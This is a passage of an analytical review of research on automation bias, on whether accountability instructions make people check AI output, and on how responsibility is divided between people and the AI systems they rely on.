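*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. In simulated flights with opportunities for omission and commission errors, accountability imposed by the researchers had no significant effect on the professional pilots' performance. But some pilots reported an internalised sense of accountability for their performance and their use of the automation. These pilots were more likely to double-check the automation against other cues and less likely to make errors.

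One explanation is that a professional pilot already answers to her airline, her regulator and her passengers, so hearing from a researcher that she is accountable adds very little. A student in a lab has much less at stake until a researcher tells her she will have to explain herself. If this is right, making people accountable should work best on those whose work nobody usually examines.

The result for internalised accountability doesn't establish that a real sense of responsibility makes pilots check more where an instruction can't, because the researchers compared pilots afterwards and had not assigned anyone to feel accountable. The checking may have come first, since a pilot who has double-checked the automation throughout a flight has good reason to say she felt accountable for how she used it. Conscientious pilots may also both check more and feel more accountable, without one causing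 the other.

Another reason for caution is that pilots describing how they had made their decisions were likely to remember expected cues that had not been there. A pilot could therefore sincerely report having confirmed a warning that nothing else supported.

### Being told to verify

A simpler approach is to order people to check. A second study in Skitka's NASA report tested this on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They used the same flight simulation as in the first study, and the aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

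The researchers told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions and another that they must. A third group also had to verify them, but first heard an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 |
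| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Must verify, with an explanation of typical errors | 2.59 |

Skitka concludes that explaining the errors reduced commission errors. The "Verify" prompt, which ordered people to verify, had no significant effect. Nothing the researchers tried reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

The figures support the first half of this conclusion better than the second. The report gives an F of 12.80 for the effect of training (F compares the differences between groups with the variation within them). But with 32 crews in each group, its averages and standard deviations imply an F of only about 3.8. This is still statistically significant, but the only clear difference is between the crews who heard about typical errors and those who had the ordinary training. Crews ordered to verify fell between the two, so the order may have helped a little.

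Explaining omission errors didn't prevent them. When the aid wrongly tells a student that a gauge is in the red zone, she at least knows when to look and which gauge to check. When the aid misses an event, nothing prompts her, so she has to keep watching every gauge and the map. The "Verify" prompt couldn't help because it appeared only when the aid gave an instruction. Similarly, a writer who has to verify every correction from her spell checker may notice that "Throne" is wrong, but the rule gives her no reason to look twice at "not".

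The study also tested whether a second person would help. Both members of a pair had to monitor the instruments, but the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. Pairs made about as many errors as people working alone. If each person had independently missed 31% of the six unannounced events, a pair would have missed only about 10%, or 0.6 events on average. The two people were clearly not acting as independent checks. Each may have left the monitoring to the other, as diffusion of responsibility would predict, or the co-pilots may have been busy with the multiplication.

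### Telling recruiters that they are responsible

Kupfer and colleagues tested a more modern kind of instruction in their hiring exercise. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, imagined they were recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose and rank five of ten applicants. Everyone read a description of the dashboard, and 28 people read nothing else.

Another 33 also read how the AI produced its assessments, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all the relevant information before deciding. The remaining 32 read about Article 22 of the GDPR. They learned that they were obliged to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. (In the end, nobody asked them to justify anything.)

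People who read the responsibility instruction scored an average of 3.50 out of 5 for feeling responsible, compared with 2.64 for those who read only the description and 2.70 for those who read the warning about errors. The instruction therefore seemed to work, but the researchers measured this with a single statement, in which participants said that they had checked the dashboard's assessment because they felt responsible for the decision due to the GDPR.

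This statement combines three claims. Someone who felt entirely responsible but hadn't checked should disagree with it, and so should someone who checked out of conscientiousness, without thinking about data protection law. Only the responsibility group had just read about that law, so its members could have scored higher without feeling any more responsible than the others.

The researchers also recorded which pages people opened. Behind the front page, each applicant had an overview page, detailed pages on education, abilities and personality, and a record of a conversation with a chatbot.

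| Average per person | Description only | Warning about errors | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Chatbot records opened, first job | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Chatbot records opened, second job | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

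People who read the warning opened significantly more detailed pages for the first job and significantly more chatbot records for the second. The responsibility group did not differ significantly from the people who read only the description. The responsibility instruction may still have had an effect, because with about 31 people per group the researchers could reliably detect only large differences. For the first job, the responsibility group opened about two more detailed pages than the description-only group, but the confidence interval runs from four fewer to eight more, which includes an effect as large as the warning's (about seven pages).

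The warning seems to have changed where people looked more than how long they looked. For the second job, people who read the warning spent an average of 337 seconds on the pages behind the front page, while those who read only the description spent 344. The warned group spent more of that time on the detailed pages and chatbot records.

Participants may also fall into two quite different groups, which an average doesn't show. For the first job, people who read only the description opened an average of 7.4 overview pages, with a standard deviation of 4.1. If there was one such page for each of the ten applicants and repeat visits didn't count, this is nearly the largest spread possible. Twenty people who opened all ten pages and eight who opened only one would produce almost exactly these figures. In that case, an instruction could raise the average only by getting the other eight to open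 more pages.

None of the instructions led to better choices, but across all participants, those who looked at more overview and detailed pages chose better, with correlations between .34 and .49. People could find the planted errors without opening the detailed pages, so some of the warned group's extra checking may have been unnecessary. Every group also chose more than four of the five suitable applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. Yet the warned group rated its own choices significantly higher than the group with only the description did. An employer who relied on these ratings would have thought the warning had improved decisions.

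Kupfer and colleagues offer two explanations for why the responsibility instruction failed. The first comes from earlier research, in which people performed better when they were responsible for how they made a decision but not when they were responsible for its outcome. This doesn't fit the experiment very well, since participants given the instruction were told they would be asked about their reasoning. The second is that people who take part in an experiment expect the researchers to evaluate them. If participants in all three groups already expected this, the instruction would have made less difference.

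### Having to answer to a manager

In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz (2026) reach a much more confident conclusion. Based on six online experiments with 1,370 participants, they argue that the main cause of "AI complacency" is a lack of accountability for monitoring an AI's output.

In the first experiment, people imagined that they worked for a marketing agency and reviewed four AI-written posts for a clothes shop. Two posts were accurate. One wrongly claimed that the shop was open 24 hours a day, and another offered free shipping on all orders, when only orders above $50 qualified. One version of the instructions told people to verify the posts thoroughly, submit them to a manager and justify their decisions. The other told people that they were responsible only for basic verification and that the posts could go to the client without a manager's review.

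Participants who felt less accountable reported more complacency, and more complacent participants were more likely to accept the two inaccurate posts. Complacency made no significant difference to acceptance of the accurate posts. Le and Kunz found the link between accountability and complacency again among 160 retail workers, and in imagined tasks such as handling refunds and warranty claims. In the refund task, the link was strongest when the procedure was complicated and the participant also had several other urgent jobs.

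These results are weaker evidence about cause and effect than they may appear. Le and Kunz assigned the instructions at random, but their main analyses used participants' own ratings of how accountable they felt. Someone who takes pride in careful work might rate herself as accountable and deny being complacent, whichever instruction she read. The article does not report the most direct test, a comparison of how many inaccurate posts the two groups accepted.

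Taken at face value, the analyses also suggest modest effects. In the first experiment, the two groups' ratings of their accountability differed by only 0.44 points. If half of the people with the stricter instruction accepted the post with the wrong opening hours, the reported coefficients imply that less accountability, acting through complacency, would raise this to about 52% in the other group. In another experiment, which used an email from a car dealership, the ratings differed by about 2.8 points, and the same calculation gives a rise from 50% to 57%.

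The instructions also make it hard to call less checking "complacency". People in the less accountable group had just read that their job was only to do basic verification, so if they checked less, they were doing what their imaginary employer had asked. A real employee given those instructions might reasonably assume that the company thought thorough checking wasn't worth the time.

Much of the apparent disagreement with Kupfer and colleagues therefore comes from what each team measured. In both cases, people who were made responsible rated their own responsibility or accountability higher. Le and Kunz connect such ratings with people's reports of how they check, while Kupfer and colleagues recorded the checking itself and found no clear change. Neither team showed that people given more responsibility let fewer of the AI's errors through.

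### What people expect to answer for

The two papers also differ on whether people should answer for how they decide or for the result. The research that Kupfer and colleagues cite supports making them answer for how they decide. In Le and Kunz's last experiment, participants reviewed an AI-written letter about a warranty claim. Some learned that their employer would judge them on whether they followed the company's procedures, whatever the result, and others that it would judge them on results, including the customer's satisfaction. More complacent participants were more prone to commission errors when judged on procedure, but not when judged on results.

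Both findings could be right, because being responsible for a process can mean two things. A recruiter may have to explain why she ranked one applicant above another, which is difficult if she never read their applications. Or she may have to show that she completed each step on a form, which she can do without thinking about either applicant. Le and Kunz tested something closer to completing a form. Their study also doesn't establish that judging people on results prevents errors in general, since doing so made no significant difference for participants with average complacency.

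Whether somebody will ask questions afterwards may matter more than how the duty is worded. Wilkins had 40 people play a simulation in which they could share resources with an automated partner. He told half of them that he would interview them afterwards and the other half that he was not collecting data. No authority figure was present while they played. The two groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in their scores. The title of the later journal article, *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), indicates that the accountable players shared more.

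However, the groups' ratings of their own accountability did not differ significantly. This suggests that an expected interview can change what people do without changing how accountable they say they feel. The evidence is only suggestive, because Wilkins asked how prepared people were to justify their decisions, and someone can worry about an interview because she feels unprepared. Sharing resources is also not the same as checking, and people who believed that nobody was collecting data may have treated the exercise as a game.

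Expecting questions does not always encourage independent thought. Wilkins cites a review of accountability research by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that the benefits were usually greatest when people knew before deciding that they would be accountable, but did not know who the audience would be. If a recruiter knows that her manager admires the new software, the easiest decision to defend is the one the software recommended, so making her accountable could increase her reliance on it. The same could happen in a hospital that requires doctors to explain in writing why they overruled a diagnostic aid, but never why they agreed with it.

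### Knowing where to look

A person who wants to check carefully still has to know what to check, which may be why information about errors has worked better than reminders of responsibility. The warning in the hiring exercise was that the system could be wrong and that people needed to look at the underlying information. The effective training in Skitka's simulation described the two mistakes people typically make with an aid. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor the statement that the GDPR made recruiters responsible included such information.

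In the hiring exercise, people who read the warning checked more than people who read only the description, although the two groups had almost the same responsibility score. The score is a poor measure, but the result is some evidence against the view that people fail to check mainly because they feel less responsible. The warned participants may have cared no more about the decision than the others did. They had learned that the dashboard was more likely to be wrong than they had assumed, which gives anyone who cares about the decision more reason to check.

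People may check an AI's output more if they have experienced its errors than if they have only been warned about them. Kupfer and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people who encountered an aid's mistakes during training then verified its output more. They suggest that employers deliberately put errors into a system and point them out when staff miss them. For example, a recruitment system could occasionally rank an invented applicant far too high, and the employer would tell the recruiter if she invited him. She would learn what such errors look like and how often she misses them. The employer would have to keep changing the errors, because a recruiter who has learned to look for an unrecognised academic title may still overlook a missing qualification.

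## Does using AI change how responsible people feel?

In the experiments on accountability, researchers changed people's instructions and then looked at how they checked. To test whether reliance weakens people's sense of responsibility, researchers instead have to change how people work with an AI and then ask them how responsible they feel.

The answer can also depend on who is asked. A loan officer who works with an AI can report how responsible she felt for a decision, while a customer who hears about it can only judge how responsible she was. The two may disagree, as the dairy's control-room operators and their colleagues did. Many recent studies ask people in the customer's position, or ask people to imagine being the loan officer. Both methods can indicate how much blame users of AI should expect, but neither measures how responsible those users feel.

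### Programming with a partner and an AI

Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming*, studied 20 computer science students in ten pairs whose members already knew each other. Each student did three 17-minute programming tasks. In one, the student worked alone with an AI assistant. In the other two, the pair worked together, once with a shared assistant whose messages both could see and once with a personal assistant each, which the partner couldn't see. The assistant tended to give hints rather than complete solutions.

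The researchers measured how much of the submitted code the AI had written and how many of its suggestions the students used. After each task, students rated from 1 to 7 the statement "I felt responsible for understanding the AI's suggestions before applying them" and another that the AI felt too disruptive.

| | Alone with the AI | With a partner and a shared AI | With a partner and personal AIs |
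|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by the AI | 23.1% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| AI suggestions used | 83.1% | 67.2% | 45.0% |
| Felt responsible for understanding suggestions | 2.80 | 6.05 | 2.60 |
| Found the AI disruptive | 6.01 | 2.71 | 6.18 |

The amount of AI-written code did not consistently predict how responsible students felt. Students who relied more on the AI felt less responsible when those who worked alone are compared with those who shared an AI, but the other comparisons do not show this pattern. The two partner conditions had almost the same amount of AI-written code, yet their ratings differed by more than three points. Students working alone submitted far more AI-written code than students with personal assistants but felt about equally responsible.

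Being watched may explain this. One student said they would try to understand the code before using it if someone could see their prompts. With personal assistants, a partner could see the code but not the conversation with the AI. Perhaps having a partner is enough to make people write their own code, while a partner who can also see the AI's suggestions makes them feel they ought to understand those suggestions. If so, reliance and felt responsibility can change for different reasons.

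However, the statement about responsibility covers only the duty to examine what the AI suggests. A programmer who ignores a suggestion may feel no duty to understand it and still regard the whole program as hers. Students with personal assistants used fewer than half of the suggestions and found the AI disruptive, so their low ratings may mean only that they didn't feel obliged to examine its suggestions.

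The two partner conditions also differ more in reliance than they appear to from the figures for code. Students used more of the suggestions when they shared an AI, although Daryanto and colleagues counted a suggestion as used even if the students only discussed it or asked a follow-up question. The estimates for AI-written code are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals from 0.2% to about 9% in both partner conditions. One pair took 56% of its code from the AI, so a simple average across ten pairs would be at least 5.6%. The published percentages come from a statistical model and are better read as estimates for a typical pair.

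Even if the two groups matched exactly, the comparison couldn't show whether people still feel responsible when an AI writes most of a program, because both groups used hardly any AI-written code.

Another result fits the view that people feel less responsible as they rely more on AI. Students tended to submit more AI-written code in later tasks and to feel less responsible for understanding the assistant's suggestions, regardless of the order of the tasks. Greater reliance and a weaker sense of responsibility could be reinforcing each other, but tiredness could also explain the pattern. Daryanto and colleagues suggest that students became both more familiar with the assistant and more tired over the 90-minute session.

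### Advice and restricted choice

People may also feel less responsible because they had help, whether from a person or a machine. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, cite a 2024 study of ethical decisions in which people who received advice felt the same level of shared responsibility whether the advice came from an AI or a human. An AI adviser doesn't seem to weaken felt responsibility more than a human one, but this comparison doesn't show how responsible people would have felt without advice.

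In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) made some participants rely completely on an AI. The 274 participants watched an autonomous drone and had to choose an action whenever it got into difficulty. The AI left one, two, four or all six of the possible actions available. In the first nine rounds, one of the available actions always saved the drone, so participants with only one option could hardly fail to save it.

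These participants made more accurate decisions than the others, but they felt less autonomous. They also found the task less meaningful than people with two or six options did. The gap in felt autonomy was at most half a point on a seven-point scale after the first decision, and between 0.6 and 0.9 points after the ninth. A short experiment could easily miss an effect that grows with repeated decisions.

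People left with two options after the AI ruled out four didn't feel significantly less autonomous than people with all six. If felt responsibility works the same way, people might still feel responsible after a good deal of help, and feel much less so only when they have no choice left, but this is a guess. Faas and colleagues asked about responsibility after a final crash that nobody could prevent, but didn't report the answers. Someone can also feel that she had no choice and still feel responsible for the crash.

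### Sharing blame with a colleague or an AI

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* that when something goes wrong, people blame the employee rather than the AI, although employees might expect the opposite. In four online studies, 1,801 people read about a bank team that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants or lending them more than they could repay. The team was either an employee and an AI or two employees, and nothing in the story indicated which member had caused the mistake.

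Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score meant more responsibility for one particular employee. Some participants imagined being that employee, while others judged a stranger. The last column of the table gives the difference between the two kinds of team in standard deviations.

| Study and mistake | Whose responsibility | Teamed with an AI | Teamed with a colleague | Difference |
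|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | One's own, imagined | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2: falsified finances | A stranger's | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2: filing error | A stranger's | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3: irresponsible lending | One's own, imagined | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4: discrimination | A stranger's | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4: discrimination | One's own, imagined | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

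The employee received between 7 and 13 more points when the other team member was an AI. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, and the first study's result was only modestly significant, but the difference was clear in the three later studies. The difference hardly depended on whether the mistake was serious or just involved wrong file numbers.

Nyilasy and colleagues emphasise that people assigned responsibility to themselves when they could have blamed the AI, but the effect was smaller than this suggests. People who imagined working with an AI took between 48% and 59% of the responsibility, compared with slightly less than half for people who imagined working with a colleague. Accepting blame is also easier when the bank is imaginary and nobody can lose a bonus or a job.

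More importantly, these studies compare working with an AI to working with a human colleague, not to working alone. Participants assigned the AI between 35 and 52 points of responsibility out of 100, whereas an employee who made the same mistake alone would have no teammate to share responsibility with. An AI may therefore leave an employee with more of the blame than a colleague would, but less than she would face alone.

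### Why observers hold the human responsible

Nyilasy and colleagues explain their results by how free people think each team member is to choose, which they call autonomy. In the second study, participants who read about an employee working with an AI rated the employee as far more autonomous than the AI, while those who read about two employees rated them almost equally. In a statistical analysis, these ratings accounted for about 44% of the difference in responsibility.

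The researchers also tested two other explanations, and the results supported neither. One was that working with an AI threatens employees' sense of their own worth, so they take responsibility to prove that they still matter. But people who imagined working with an AI did not report significantly more of this threat, and those who felt more threatened took less responsibility. The other was that people blame an AI less because they think it has less of a mind. Participants did think an AI had less of a mind, but how much of a mind they attributed to the teammate did not predict how they divided responsibility.

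The evidence for autonomy as the explanation is still indirect, because the researchers never described one AI as more autonomous than another. Participants rated autonomy on similar scales just after dividing the responsibility, so some may have wanted their answers to match. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* supports the explanation more directly. Its participants considered a supervisor more responsible for the wrongful action of a supervised AI or robot than for that of a completely autonomous one. When the system was autonomous, they assigned more responsibility to the others who might be held liable.

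*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which people read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement. They rated the responsibility of the human and the AI separately, from 1 to 7.

| AI involvement | Human responsibility | AI responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Moderate | 4.44 | 3.22 |
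| High | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The human's responsibility falls at each step, but by less than the AI's rises between moderate and high involvement, where the AI's goes up 1.54 points and the human's goes down 0.57. A scale that makes people divide 100 points between the human and the AI can't show this difference, because every point added for the AI has to be taken from the human.

The scenarios also described how much authority the human had and how far she could intervene, so participants may have been judging her lack of authority rather than her reliance on the AI. A lawyer who may overrule a system but never does is relying on it heavily, and observers have good reason to judge her differently from a lawyer who isn't allowed to overrule it.

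Observers sometimes blame people who lack control. As its title indicates, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* reports the kind of unfair blame that Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Being formally in charge of a car or a decision may be enough to attract blame, even when the person could have done very little.

### Responsibility for following advice

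In the bank scenarios, nobody knew who had caused the mistake. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra studied a case in which one person clearly made the decision. Participants could keep 100 points, which were worth money, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity. Some first read advice from a human or an AI to make either the selfish or the generous choice.

A separate group of 633 people in the United States then evaluated such choices. They knew the recommendation and its source, but did not read the advice itself. They divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all on the decision-maker) to 100 (all on the adviser).

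When someone followed selfish advice, evaluators assigned 37.8 points of responsibility to a human adviser and 35.7 to an AI adviser. When someone chose selfishly against a human's generous advice, the adviser received only 15.9. Whether the person followed the advice therefore made a difference of about 22 points, while whether the adviser was a human or an AI made a difference of about two. Evaluators held the person who made the choice mainly responsible in every case.

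The 15.9 points are odd because the adviser had recommended the opposite of what the decision-maker did. Some evaluators may have been reluctant to use the end of the scale, so the scores may not be exact shares of responsibility. People can also follow advice without relying on it. Someone who had already decided to keep all 100 points would appear to follow selfish advice, even though it hadn't affected their decision.

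Evaluators could also pay some of their own money to reduce the decision-maker's earnings. They punished selfish people less when those people had followed selfish advice, but it made no difference whether the advice came from a human or an AI. Leib and colleagues suggest that a two-point difference in responsibility may be too small to affect how much people will pay to punish someone. The responsibility scale also drew attention to the adviser, whereas evaluators could punish only the decision-maker.

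As in the bank studies, people assigned slightly more responsibility to a human when the other party was an AI rather than a person. The difference was much smaller here, perhaps because the evaluators knew who had made the final choice. Whether an employee's teammate was an AI or a person may matter to observers mainly when they can't tell what she did herself.

### When people call an AI a tool

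Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that observers divide responsibility between the user and a newer AI system even when the system is only a tool. The spell-checker argument, which treats software as a tool and its user as the person who answers for the result, therefore doesn't fully describe how observers judge these systems.

Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes a study in which 940 participants judged a driver who used a warning system either with or without AI. Participants strongly agreed that the AI assistant was just a tool, but they still considered it partly responsible for how the driver fared. They did not divide responsibility this way when the system had no AI. It made no difference whether the AI assistant spoke to the driver or made the steering wheel vibrate, so a humanlike voice doesn't explain the result.

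A basic spell checker resembles the system without AI. If the same pattern holds for writing, readers might consider a program partly responsible for a letter because they know it uses AI, even if it underlines the same words as an older program. Researchers could test this by repeating Figueredo and Varnhagen's essay experiment and telling some readers that the writer had used an AI tool. The original readers judged the essays in 2005, when few would have thought of a spell checker as AI.

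Longin and colleagues' result doesn't refute the spell-checker argument. Two parties can be responsible for the same outcome, as when a driver speeds and a mechanic has neglected her brakes. Observers also gave the AI assistant less blame when the driver had an accident than credit when she avoided one, and the argument's third premise is about blame. A writer who uses an AI tool might therefore have to share the praise for a good letter but still take most of the blame for mistakes.

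The result weakens the inference from "this is a tool" to "its user alone is responsible". Anyone who extends the argument to a hiring score or a diagnostic aid has to show that people treat these systems as they treat a spell checker, and the fact that people call them tools isn't enough to show this.

### Inverse, independent or positive

In most of the observers' judgements, more reliance went with less responsibility. People held a human less responsible for a legal decision when an AI was more involved, and they held a decision-maker who followed advice less responsible than one who rejected it. But someone who reads in a story that an AI was heavily involved can't see whether the lawyer spent an hour checking its work. The lawyer knows what she did, so she won't necessarily feel less responsible even if observers judge her to be.

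The evidence from users is more mixed. Three findings fit an inverse relation. Students felt less responsible for understanding suggestions when they worked alone than when they shared an AI. Writers became less willing to take responsibility for criticised text when AI had helped. When their system was better, quality inspectors agreed less strongly that a human remains responsible. The evidence from the writers is the most direct, because they were considering whether to answer for a finished product.

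Results from the two partner conditions in the programming study fit better with the view that how responsible people feel is independent of how much the AI does. So do results from students who searched circuit boards after a robot had searched them, who felt about as responsible as those who worked alone. Both studies were small, and failing to find a link is weaker evidence than finding one. But they do show that if people feel less responsible when AI does more, the effect is weak enough for other influences to hide it. In the programming study, having a partner who could see the AI's suggestions affected students' ratings more than the amount of code the AI wrote did.

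None of these studies shows that relying more on an AI makes people feel more responsible. The bank studies come closest, but they varied whether the employee's teammate was a person or an AI and did not specify how much the employee relied on it. A bank that replaces one of two loan officers with an AI should expect customers to hold the remaining officer more responsible for mistakes. If it instead gives the AI to an officer who used to work alone, customers may well hold her less responsible than before.

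## Who answers when someone followed a wrong recommendation

Studies of observers show whom people blame when an AI's advice turns out badly, but not whom they ought to blame. Accountability could depend on a person's role, so that a doctor who signs a diagnosis answers for it however she reached it. It could instead depend on control, so that she answers only for what she was able to notice and change. The person in a role usually has control, because organisations tend to give a job to someone who can do it, but they may lack it when an aid does most of the work.

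### Not looking, and looking but deferring

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, judge a person who followed a wrong recommendation by how she treated the evidence against it. In weak automation bias, she follows the recommendation without consulting contrary evidence that was available to her. In strong automation bias, she follows it despite having seen that evidence.

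In an example adapted from theirs, a program classifies a lung nodule as benign even though the nodule has irregular, spiky edges and the patient has smoked for years, both well-known warning signs. A radiologist who discharges the patient without opening the scan shows weak automation bias. Her colleague shows strong automation bias if he notices both signs, concludes that the nodule is probably not benign, and still discharges the patient because he trusts the program's classification more than his own judgment.

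Jovchevski and colleagues liken the weak form to negligence. The radiologist meant no harm, but she ought to have known better, given her job and the evidence available to her. They illustrate it with an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. In the simpler cases, wrong advice increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, compared with no advice. Students made the commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the wrong advice.

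JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, applies a negligence formula to AI oversight that weighs the burden of a precaution against the expected loss, much like the earlier arithmetic about when to check. The radiologist's precaution was to open the scan, which takes a minute or two, and the possible harm was an untreated cancer. The formula is harder to apply when nobody knows how often a system fails or what it would take to detect a failure.

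The difficulty of checking also limits blame in the philosophers' account. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible only if someone with the expertise the role requires could recognise that it contradicts the aid. If bad design or an unreasonable workload puts the evidence out of practical reach, they don't call the resulting error automation bias. They apply this to Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to generate lists of targets. Analysts reportedly approved targets after only a few seconds. If the analysts had no time to verify a target, they argue, the wrongful deaths resulted from wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not from automation bias. That puts more of the blame on whoever decided how the analysts would work.

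Strong automation bias is a different kind of failure, because the radiologist's colleague did look. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that someone who makes a life-and-death decision must be able to justify it with reasons that concern the particular case. "The nodule looked suspicious, but the program is usually right" is a reason for trusting the program in general, which they consider insufficient when the stakes are high, because the hospital keeps a human involved so that somebody will be ready to challenge the program's output. The colleague could still follow the program, provided he has thought critically about this patient and endorses the decision himself.

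### When deferring is reasonable

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to an AI can be rational, especially when the system is much better than people at a task they can't verify. But they deny that low confidence in your own judgement always excuses it. In their example, a loan officer thinks that an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't sure. An AI labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that gig workers were underrepresented in the AI's training data, which gives him a specific reason to doubt it about this applicant, but he ignores that and defers because the AI has usually been right.

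The example is convincing because of that specific reason. Without such a reason, deferring to a more accurate system may be the best thing a conscientious person can do. The students who inspected rectangles with a strong system would have decided better if they had deferred to it more often.

An experiment by Rosbach and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell culpable deference to an AI from sensible deference. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in samples, with and without an AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts gave up their own assessment for the AI's, which made the estimate better in 29 cases and worse in 38. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence of strong automation bias, counting only the 38 worse estimates as bias.

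A pathologist who deferred for the same reason in two cases could therefore count as biased in one and not the other, depending on a result she couldn't know in advance. The totals also don't show that deferring was a bad policy, since a split of 38 to 29 could easily occur if changes were equally likely to help or harm. It would be fairer to judge her in each case by whether she had reason to distrust the AI about that sample.

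Jovchevski and colleagues' account also contains a reason to blame the person less. They argue that strong automation bias undermines autonomy. The radiologist's colleague acted against his own judgement, and someone who repeatedly abandons correct judgements for wrong advice may have lost some of her capacity to revise her beliefs. They trace part of the problem to employers. Staff who have to write a long justification whenever they overrule a system, but none when they agree with it, may stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide. We normally excuse people to some extent when others have weakened their ability to decide for themselves, and an employer who sets up such a rule should share the blame for the deference it encourages.

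### Responsibility for being in that position

A person may also work with a system that she can't second-guess. The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven called such a person "epistemically enslaved", and *How to be a responsible slave* (Rooksby, 2009) reconstructs and criticises his argument. An air traffic controller, for example, depends on a system for information that she can't assess. She can't follow what all its computers are doing, they may contain hidden errors, and she has to decide quickly without outside help. Van den Hoven concludes that she can't think for herself about what to do or fully justify her decision to others, so she isn't morally responsible for a disaster that the system's error causes.

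In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, van den Hoven adds a "meta-task responsibility", a higher-order duty to make sure one can fulfil one's other duties. An air traffic controller must keep aircraft apart, and she must also make sure her working conditions let her do so without causing harm. Without this duty, enslavement would seem to excuse almost anyone who follows an opaque system under time pressure. On Rooksby's reading, the duty makes enslavement a partial excuse at best. The controller may have had no real choice when the system wrongly reported a clear runway, but she can still be answerable for working in a position where she couldn't question it.

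Van den Hoven later developed a related idea with Filippo Santoni de Sio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains that they compare such cases to a drunk driver who causes an accident. The driver may be incapable of controlling the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. The comparison is less fair to many employees, because the driver could easily have stayed sober, whereas a nurse whose hospital installs a system for calculating doses may have to use it or resign.

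Rooksby thinks van den Hoven first excuses people too readily and then demands too much of them. A controller who can see an aircraft on the runway isn't compelled to believe a screen that shows the runway as clear. She might still act on the screen because the system is usually more reliable than she is, even though she doesn't believe it this time. Her defence would then be that deferring was reasonable, not that she had no choice.

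People who have to accept a piece of information can still choose how to respond to it. Rooksby discusses French police officers who shot and killed a driver after a computer wrongly indicated that his car was stolen. Even if the officers couldn't have known about the error, they could presumably have stopped the car less dangerously. They are answerable for the shooting, though perhaps not for believing that the car was stolen.

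Meta-task responsibility becomes too demanding when it covers other people's work. A controller can make sure she is trained and fit for duty, but she can't find programming errors the designers missed, and a junior employee can hardly police the information her superiors enter. Rooksby argues that such duties belong first to the organisation as a whole, which should give time and training to the people it assigns them to. Individuals still have some responsibility, because most have quieter hours when they can think about how the system behaves and report anything odd. A senior radiologist who helped choose a diagnostic aid and ignored months of complaints about it therefore bears more responsibility than a trainee who started last week.

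### When nobody seems to have had control

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that sometimes neither the operator nor anyone else can justly be held responsible. He starts from the principle that responsibility requires control. An operator learns from a machine's instructions how it will behave, and by using it accordingly she accepts responsibility for the result. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected it.

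This division fails for machines that keep learning while people use them. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Nobody in the building had set it to leave him waiting, either. The responsibility gap consists of cases like this, in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them.

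Having an expert check everything the machine does could fill the gap. Matthias rejects this for a program that diagnoses lung cancer, because the program is meant for places without an expert, and a place that had one wouldn't need it. His argument doesn't apply to hospitals where a doctor and a program each catch errors that the other misses. But any employer who buys a system to save experts' time faces a similar difficulty if it then relies on those experts to check all the system's output.

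Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that organisations can prevent such gaps through design. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they require the people, machines and procedures to respond together to the relevant human reasons. They also require at least one person to know enough about the system, and about what is morally at stake, to answer for its behaviour. That person needn't be the operator, and in the lift example could be a building manager who knows that the lift learns by trial and error and who can switch it to a fixed schedule.

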